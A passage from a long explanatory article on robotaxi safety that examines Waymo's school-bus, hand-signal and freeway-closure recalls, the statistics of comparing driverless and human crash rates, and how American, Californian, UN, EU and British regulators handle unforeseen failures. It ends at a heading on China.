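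Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. The 12 citations in the recall filing fell within about seven weeks. At that pace, the company would have received around 34 during the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations. Any improvement would also have come at least partly from changes made after the November repair, because violations continued in December and January with that repair in place.

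### An officer hidden from view

The other recall of 19 November 2026 concerned police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished correcting the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

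When a passing lorry blocks a human driver's view of an officer who has signalled them to wait, the driver assumes the order still applies. The Waymo collision most likely happened because the software did not keep the order in force once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. If this explanation of the Waymo collision is right, making an officer's order last a few seconds longer would prevent a repeat of that collision, but it might fail when a bus blocks the view for twenty seconds. A more general fix would keep the order in force until the officer changes it or there is good evidence that nobody is directing traffic any longer.

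### Unfamiliar scenes, wrong priorities and faulty updates

Two of the checklist's five questions have the same answer in every case. The right response had not changed, since a driver should stay out of a closed lane and wait for a school bus. (Software that relied only on a stored map would face concept shift, because the map does not show the closure.) There is also no sign that any of the cars was outside its stated limits. The answers to the other three questions differ between cases.

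| Case | Unlike the training data? | Sensed and represented correctly? | Software changed? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | The signs, perhaps | No, it missed the closures | No sign of it | Failure to recognise, possibly covariate shift |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | The mix of cones and traffic, perhaps | Unclear | Possibly, after the April changes | Wrong priority, failure to recognise, or both |
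| Freeway entries, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Apparently not | Yes, by the June repair and perhaps since | A repair that did not cover every variant |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No | Bus detected, intentions mispredicted | Yes, by the August release | Faulty update that exposed a wrong priority |
| School bus, January 2026 | No | Uncertain, then wrong human advice | Yes, but not the evident cause | Failure of the fallback |
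| Officer's hand signals, 2026 | The blocked view, perhaps | Until the view was blocked | No sign of it | Probably a failure to remember |

Novelty explains at most part of this. Roadworks and school buses are common on American roads, and Waymo attributed the first school-bus failures to its own update. Covariate shift is most plausible for the Phoenix ramps, where the cars did not recognise the closures, but only if the signs or their surroundings were rare in the training data. Waymo has not said whether they were.

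Distribution shift within the software could still have played a part in the school-bus case, as in the earlier Celsius example. The new prediction method may have produced values that the component handling priority vehicles had rarely or never received.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman groups the roadworks and school-bus failures with the company's flood recall. In each case, he argues, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix that turned out not to be enough, and issued a recall only after prominent news stories. He concludes that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice", because a company can't track every hazard in real time. He wrote this in June, and the autumn entries strengthen his case. They came after a formal recall remedy had reached the whole fleet, so hurried fixes were not the only problem.

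Koopman also asks whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning has made repairs harder. This is plausible because retraining a shared network to handle cones can alter its behaviour in scenes without them. The school-bus filing doesn't settle the question, because it describes a change in one part of the software that disrupted another, which can also happen in a modular pipeline.

### Testing a repair on scenes it was not built for

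A repair should at least pass a replay of the original failure. To show that it generalises, it must also be tested on variants that the engineers did not use while designing it. For freeway closures, a separate team could vary the type of sign, the gaps between cones, the lighting, the traffic in the next lane and whether the closure is on the map. The engineers would finish the software before seeing these variants. In the ROSE-Drive experiments, success rates were clearly higher after the developers had studied the test, so results from a test suite that engineers use every week are too favourable.

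The team should also run the old software on the same variants, because a high score shows improvement only if the old version does worse. The test should include scenes where the car ought to drive past cones, such as when an officer waves traffic through a line of them or a forgotten cone stands beside an open lane. Without these scenes, a car that refuses to pass any cone would score perfectly on closures, even though it would block traffic on an open freeway.

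A later update can also undo a repair. Waymo's cars did not show the school-bus fault until the August update, so a new version can fail even if the previous one worked. The company would have to repeat the variant tests with every release that changes perception, prediction or planning. For failures like the one in January, the tests have to include remote assistance. Testers could deliberately give the car a wrong answer and see whether it still drives past an extended stop arm.

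Results from the road matter too, provided the company reports encounters. As in the flood example, if a fleet passes $n$ independent closures without entering any, the true failure rate is probably below about $3/n$. Cars at the same closure aren't independent, however, because they run the same software and meet nearly the same scene. With $m$ cars passing each closure, the number of independent encounters that $n$ passes are worth is roughly

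$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0, if the cars' results at one closure are unrelated, to 1, if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose 40 cars pass each of 100 closures without a mistake. That is 4,000 successes, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.075 per cent if all were independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only about 195, and the limit rises to 1.5 per cent. A thousand different closures with four cars at each would be much better evidence, though the number of passes is the same.

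The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back onto freeways, according to Potter. It has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect encounters with real closures without letting a car drive into one. Each time a specialist takes over, engineers can continue the scene in simulation to estimate whether the car would have entered the closure. The estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, but it helps engineers avoid counting every cautious takeover as a failure or every uneventful trip as proof that the repair works.

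## What overall crash rates do and do not show

A fleet can drive into closed lanes and past stopped school buses and still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Some supporters of driverless cars conclude that odd failures matter little. They argue that people make odd mistakes too, and that delaying a car that is safer on average keeps people driving for longer. Waymo cites a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

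The conclusion follows only if the comparison with human drivers is fair, holds for deaths as well as injuries, and predicts how the cars will drive on new roads and with new software. Crashes also have to account for most of the harm the cars do.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is 841 fewer injury crashes. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent lower, at about three compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

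To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and estimates of miles travelled from the counties where the cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways. They then weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there:

$$B = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $i$ and $r_i$ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the benchmark becomes 4.8. In effect this corrects for covariate shift between the two sets of miles, by estimating how people would do on Waymo's mix of streets.

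Waymo also raised the injury benchmark because, according to a national estimate, about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. The result doesn't depend on the adjustment, because Waymo made none for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off an airbag, and the reductions for those are 95 and 82 per cent respectively.

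The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the 68 per cent figure anywhere between about 59 and 75 per cent.

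The overall figure combines cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample. The check supports Waymo's claim of a large reduction, but it is only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes, so the check tests the company's method more than its data.

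### Whether the miles are alike

Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The weighting partly addresses this, because the people in the benchmark drove in the same areas, but it can't correct for conditions missing from both Waymo's data and the benchmark. The benchmark has no freeways, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't cover the kind of road on which Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. It also has almost no snow, and Waymo's Denver service opened only after the period the data cover.

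Crash rates also vary by hour. People do 1.5 per cent of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are several times the average, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Waymo's share of miles in those hours is about four times the human share. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched the human benchmark to the fleet's hours and locations over 127 million miles. They found that the fleet had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 88), so a mismatch in hours doesn't explain Waymo's advantage.

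The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a robotaxi that replaces average drivers, but it overstates the safety benefit of replacing a sober taxi driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Newer vehicles explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

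Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in the federal crash reports were empty. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer about the size of the benefit across all crashes, but it does not show how badly a passenger fares in one.

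### Too few deaths to count

If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, the same limit as for the freeway closures: with no deaths in $n$ miles, the rate is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, made the equivalent calculation for the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

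$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

Waymo's total is now almost exactly this distance, but the distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Even a record without deaths would show only that the fleet was no deadlier than average, not that it was safer.

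Showing an improvement takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate as low as the human one to within 20 per cent would require $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which a fleet would take 8.8 billion miles to record. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct for a handful of deaths but makes little difference at 96.

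The human crash rate also varies by place. Waymo found that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and the national average is about three times Boston's rate. If deaths follow the same pattern, a fleet in Boston would need to drive about 825 million miles without a death to show that it matches local drivers.

Developers can argue that they already have evidence of a car's safety before they release it, since they test it extensively. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes this evidence by using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new observations. In its example, a fleet with no deaths needs substantially fewer miles than RAND's method requires. But if the fleet has 43 deaths, about as many as RAND's 5-billion-mile case implies, the paper's cautious Bayesian method requires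 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives.

Serious-injury crashes provide indirect evidence about deaths. A fleet that has three of these crashes when human drivers would have had 58 probably kills fewer people too, because similar collisions cause serious injuries and deaths. This inference is weaker for failures in unfamiliar situations, which might be rare but unusually deadly.

### From past miles to future ones

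All these calculations assume that future miles will be like past ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher writing on an engineering mailing list defends them, arguing that a safety claim that fails even under this assumption is certainly too optimistic. Passing this test tells us much less, because a robotaxi company changes its software and the roads it drives on all the time.

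Insurers face this problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method that forecasts a city's crash rate as

$$Z \times \text{the city's own rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{the average of all cities}.$$

The weight $Z$ grows with the amount of data from the city itself. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang estimated weights between 0.12 and 0.46. With a weight of 0.3, a city with eight crashes per million miles would get a forecast of about 6.3 if the average were 5.6. A city with no data has a weight of zero, so its forecast comes entirely from other cities. Jang adjusts that forecast for how similar the streets are, but estimates that it would take data from about twelve cities to detect the advantage of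 a learned measure of similarity.

Each software release also changes how the system drives. Waymo pools data across releases because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. Suppose a new release covers 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The rule of three puts its rate below 0.15 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, which is better than the human benchmark of 0.21. But the fleet's past rate is about 0.011, and a release with ten times that rate would still have an 11 per cent chance of producing the same clean record.

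A fault shared by the whole fleet could in principle cancel out the reduction in crashes. Waymo's latest recall covered 4,488 cars. To offset the 841 injury crashes the company says it has avoided, one fault would have to cause an injury crash in nearly a fifth of those cars, which is hard to imagine. To offset the 55 serious ones, it would have to cause a serious crash in about one car in 80. No fault has done this, and Waymo can order its cars off the road, but the company's confidence intervals assume crashes are independent, so they leave out this risk. Even if such a fault had a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, there would be an 81 per cent chance of four years passing without one.

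### Weak spots inside a good average

An average can also hide a condition in which the cars do badly now, as in the foggy city. Suppose 3 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes happen in a certain kind of difficult light, and a robotaxi's injury crash rate in that light is twice theirs. If the robotaxi had 88 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all other conditions, it would still have 82 per cent fewer overall.

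A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang summarises, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching the crashes by circumstances. The automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most situations, but they crashed 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning.

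These figures are a reason to test cars in low sun, but they don't estimate a robotaxi's risk. The sample mixes driverless cars with cars that a human was supervising. Crash reports also don't record how many miles each kind of car drove at dawn, so differences in the time of day they drove could distort the result. Scanlon and colleagues had mileage by the hour and found that Waymo's rates of injury and airbag crashes were lower than the human rates in every time period they examined. But each period was several hours long, which could hide a problem that lasts for half an hour around sunrise.

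Jang's comparison seems to contradict the finding on turns. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But Jang restricted the sample to driverless cars, looked at one kind of turn, and measured shares of crashes, not rates. Shares and rates can move in opposite directions. If a fleet cuts crashes from 10 to 2 per million miles, and crashes at dawn from 1 to 0.4, the share at dawn doubles from 10 to 20 per cent even though driving at dawn has become safer.

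Waymo's breakdown by type of crash avoids this problem because it is based on miles driven. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48 per cent fewer than expected, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused most of them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than people did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

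### What the federal records can bear

Most of this research relies on crash reports required by a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For driver assistance, they must report a crash when someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Driverless operators had to report far more. IIHS notes that, until 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Waymo (2025) records that an amendment that took effect after 16 June 2025 brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. A fall in reports after that date therefore need not mean safer driving.

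The order does not require companies to report mileage, so crash counts alone cannot show which companies crash more often per mile. For example, a company with 4,000 crashes in four billion miles has a fifth of the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 20 million miles. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of driver-assistance reports, but Lambert accepts that it probably also has the most assisted miles. Among driverless companies, only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else, and Waymo's good record does not show how safe its competitors are.

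Even with mileage for both, comparing driver assistance with driverless service would be misleading. A crash rate for driver assistance measures the software and the driver together. The driver may prevent a crash by taking over or cause one by not paying attention. The driver also chooses where to switch the system on. A low rate could therefore result from good software, alert drivers or easy roads.

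Lambert found that Tesla also redacts the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its crash reports, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Outsiders would need the missing fields to judge whether the scene was unfamiliar, the car was outside its limits or an update had changed its behaviour. Journalists at Electrek have had to match the remaining details, such as the city, month and time of day, with local news reports of fatal crashes.

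Even the reports that companies publish in full need careful reading. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one. Fleets tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity. The companies also write the crash narratives. Jang used a language model to judge from these narratives which vehicle struck the other. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other. Teoh and colleagues coded their narratives by hand and conclude that hand coding cannot continue as fleets grow.

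These records rarely include near misses or traffic violations, because the order concerns crashes. The freeway entries and the illegal passing of school buses added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The cars that blocked emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut also harmed the city without hitting anyone. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such incidents seldom appear in the federal data. The public learned of these failures mainly from passengers, school districts, city officials and recall filings.

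## How regulators deal with situations nobody foresaw

Regulators, like the public, usually learn about a new kind of failure after it has happened. A rule can require a car to pass specified tests, but nobody had specified a test for a pickup towed backwards or a freeway lane closed by widely spaced cones. The federal braking standard that takes effect in 2029 covers stopped cars and pedestrians because engineers have known about collisions with them for decades.

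A regulator can add a test after each incident, but that is slow. In the imaginary country with 100,000 rare hazards, covering them all at a hundred tests a year would take a thousand years. Regulators therefore need ways to judge how well a company looks for hazards nobody has listed, and to act quickly when one turns up.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The main engineering standard on this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in June 2022. It covers hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs. For example, it applies when a camera works but its software mistakes a row of cones for an open lane. A camera that stops working falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.

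Engineers following the standard look for insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions that make them dangerous. In Tempe, one insufficiency was that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. The triggering condition was that the software kept changing her label as she crossed.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Earlier robotaxi cases fit into these categories.

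| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A parked van that the car has passed correctly in tests | A scene that nobody has tested but the car would handle |
| Hazardous | Deep water on a fast road, after the San Antonio flood | A pickup towed backwards, before the Phoenix collisions |

Ansys' *What Is SOTIF* explains that the aim is to reduce the number of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, mostly by discovering them. Engineers can then change the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to a person.

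ISO 21448 has separate parts for known scenarios and for the risk that remains from unknown ones. A company can estimate that second risk roughly from its logs. If a fleet meets $n$ unusual events a week, a share $N_1/N$ of them are of a new kind (the Good–Turing estimate), and the car mishandles a share $q$ of new kinds, the expected number of failures a week is

$$n \times \frac{N_1}{N} \times q.$$

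With 1,000 unusual events, 4 per cent of them new, and a $q$ of 5 per cent, the fleet should expect two a week. $q$ is the hardest of these to estimate. The best evidence for it is probably how the cars behaved the first time they encountered each kind of event in the log, before anyone had fixed anything.

A scenario's place in the table also depends on the software version. Waymo's August 2025 update moved a familiar scene, a stopped school bus, into the unknown and hazardous group, so a company has to sort its scenarios again with each release.

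The standard covers remote assistance and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as using Summon without watching the car. It provides guidance and a framework for arguing that a system is safe, but it doesn't set a threshold that the system must meet. American federal law does not require companies to follow the standard.

### An argument that someone else can check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A robotaxi company might claim first that its cars can safely carry passengers in a city with flash floods. It would support this with narrower claims: that the cars detect standing water, that they stay out of water too deep to cross, and that the company takes them off the road before a severe storm. Each claim needs evidence, such as track tests or logs, and the company should write down the assumptions each one relies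 on.

The claim about withdrawing the cars might assume that weather alerts arrive before the flooding starts. In Atlanta, the street flooded before the alerts arrived, according to Waymo. A reviewer could have questioned such an assumption beforehand by asking about a burst water main, without predicting that storm.

This is the main advantage of a safety case over a list of tests. But the company writes the argument and may leave out the premise that turns out to be false. A reviewer with little technical knowledge could easily approve a long document without noticing the omission.

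Evidence collected after release can expose some of these gaps. Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. If the cars then meet 2,000 separate closures, they should enter about two. If the claim were true and the closures were independent, eight entries would have a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, so the company would have to withdraw or revise the claim.

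### American certification and recalls

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. NHTSA says its inquiry into the Cybercab, for example, will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

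Those standards deal mostly with equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances the same. The agency called it "an independent question" whether the software brakes at the right moment, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

The exemption process involves a review before commercial use, but companies need the exemption because of a vehicle's missing manual controls, not its driving software. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied in September 2025 for permission to charge for rides in a vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA generally has to find that such a vehicle would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards. A company that puts the same software into a car with a steering wheel needs no exemption.

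NHTSA regulates driving behaviour mainly through its authority over defects. Its investigators screen complaints, crash reports and news stories, and anyone can petition for an inquiry. In September 2026 someone sent the agency three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. About two weeks later the agency opened a review to decide whether to investigate, though it had no record of a crash (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

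If the agency investigates, it starts with a preliminary evaluation, gathering data from the manufacturer. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which it requests more detailed information and sometimes runs its own tests. If it still suspects a defect, it can ask for a recall, and if the manufacturer refuses, it can order one after a hearing. The manufacturer can fight that order in court. Most companies issue a recall before then, often without a formal investigation.

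The regulatory process can take years. The preliminary stage of the inquiry into FSD in poor visibility alone took 17 months, and the Summon inquiry took nearly 15 before closing without a recall. Suppose a fault causes one incident every two million miles in a fleet that drives ten million miles a month. Fixing the fault within a month would limit it to about five incidents, while waiting 17 months for an inquiry to end would allow about 85. Correcting faults after the event works tolerably well if the failures are mild and the company acts quickly, but badly if the first incident kills someone.

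Crash reports help regulators learn sooner about problems nobody foresaw. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other exposed road user. For driverless operators, the five-day deadline also covers crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They have until the middle of the next month to report crashes that only cause significant property damage. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

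Before the order, manufacturers' regular reports to the agency arrived quarterly. They did not identify cars with automated driving, and they generally covered a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect. The order gave companies one day to report serious crashes until 2025, when an amendment extended the deadline. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline by saying that the agency's staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway. The agency estimates that the amended order cuts companies' paperwork by 39 per cent, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

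Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports criticised this change in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*. Companies may also ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. NHTSA still receives all three, so the redactions limit only what outsiders can learn.

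The order has already led to one investigation of ordinary driving skills. In May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after reviewing its crash reports and video from Texas. Avride's cars had trouble changing lanes and responding to vehicles entering their lane or stationary objects partly blocking it, such as a badly parked van. The agency could use the reports to connect several crashes, but only after they had happened.

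NHTSA can also act on failures that cause no crash and so don't have to appear in these reports. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Such an instruction is quicker than a defect case, but on its own it doesn't oblige developers to act.

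### The tests NHTSA wants to write

Morrison also hopes to finish standards for driving behaviour before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies" and write tests for them. A manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, he said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). According to the regulatory agenda that OMB publishes, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable.

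Such tests could have caught some of the failures before the first incident. If Waymo had been required to test every release on waiting beside a school bus, its August 2025 update might well have failed. But developers can train for a fixed test. The Fail2Drive model that relied on traffic cones would pass a roadworks test that always included cones.

A regulator could publish the range of conditions, such as types of sign, gaps between cones and levels of light, and then draw the trials at random. The rule would still be objective, but a car's result would no longer be certain because it would depend partly on the draw. A car that fails 1 per cent of such trials has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 of them, while one that fails 0.1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of failing at least one. NHTSA will have to give up some of Morrison's certainty if it wants to measure how a car handles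 variants its engineers have not seen.

Congress may change the framework first. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would also override state laws on automated vehicles. A House subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the transport committee has since approved rules for automated commercial vehicles in a separate highway bill, while a third bill, on motor vehicles generally, has no major provisions on automation. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

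The executive branch has meanwhile moved towards wider use of automated vehicles. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme. Companies had suggested that few would join, and safety groups doubted that a voluntary scheme would be thorough enough. In October, the Department of Transportation set out how automated vehicles, including trucks, might move beyond limited deployment (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

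### A permit that the state can restrict

California relies on federal standards for the vehicle but also licenses the operator. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a public service, and a separate agency regulates paid rides. Applicants must define their operational design domain and show that they have tested within it.

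These stages can reveal common faults before the public rides in the cars, but they reveal little about rare ones. The state's 2026 rules require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles. A hazard that occurs once per million miles has about a 5 per cent chance of occurring in that distance.

The permit matters more after something has gone wrong, because the regulator can suspend it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safe after a collision, but Cruise's software did it without detecting that someone was under the car. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise filed a federal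 recall about two weeks later.

The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, a decision also covered in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The bar came even sooner after the last construction zone incidents, and it still let Waymo drive on city streets. The 2026 rules encourage such partial measures by allowing the DMV to limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it operates or the weather it drives in, instead of stopping it completely.

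California has also made it easier to notice failures other than crashes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV. Operators must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds; emergency staff in San Francisco once waited 53 minutes. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, a power unusually well suited to unforeseen situations because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the emergency.

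These permits do not cover Level 2 systems, so the DMV has no comparable control over where private owners use Tesla's FSD. The permits also apply only within the state, so the DMV could not have made Waymo pause its freeway service elsewhere, as Waymo chose to do.

### Approval before use

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. It adopted two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also submit a safety case covering the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs'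 summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026).

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters deliberately avoided setting a single number that every car must reach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). That makes sense for failures nobody has listed, because an auditor can check whether a company tests every release on scenes its engineers haven't seen, even if the auditor could never have thought of those scenes.

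An audit of this kind would have had a good chance of catching Uber's poor oversight of its operators and the flaw in its tracking software. It might have caught the school-bus fault, if the auditors had asked how Waymo checked the effect of new predictions on old rules. It probably would not have caught the problem with the towed pickup, which a competent company could easily have missed.

The regulations also require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. On average, Waymo's record of injury crashes would comfortably meet that standard, but a competent driver doesn't follow other cars through a row of cones into roadworks. Approval authorities will have to decide whether to approve a system with a very good average despite mistakes that a competent person would never make, and they may well reach different answers at first. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated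 Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of "an evolving regulatory framework".

The American delegation voted for the regulations, but they will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes them into its own rules. Covington describes that process as lengthy and uncertain.

The European Union already had a similar system. Since 2022, national authorities there have been able to approve driverless vehicles in limited numbers, after auditing the company's safety management and running their own tests. The company must then report safety problems that appear in use. Each approval covers a particular type of system, so a software change that affects the system's approved behaviour may need a new assessment.

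Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company has to take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and giving false or incomplete safety information can be a crime. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. This should make it easier to learn from a strange failure, because the inspectors can get the company's data without first suspecting a defect. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then, so it is still untested.

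### China after the Xiaomi crash

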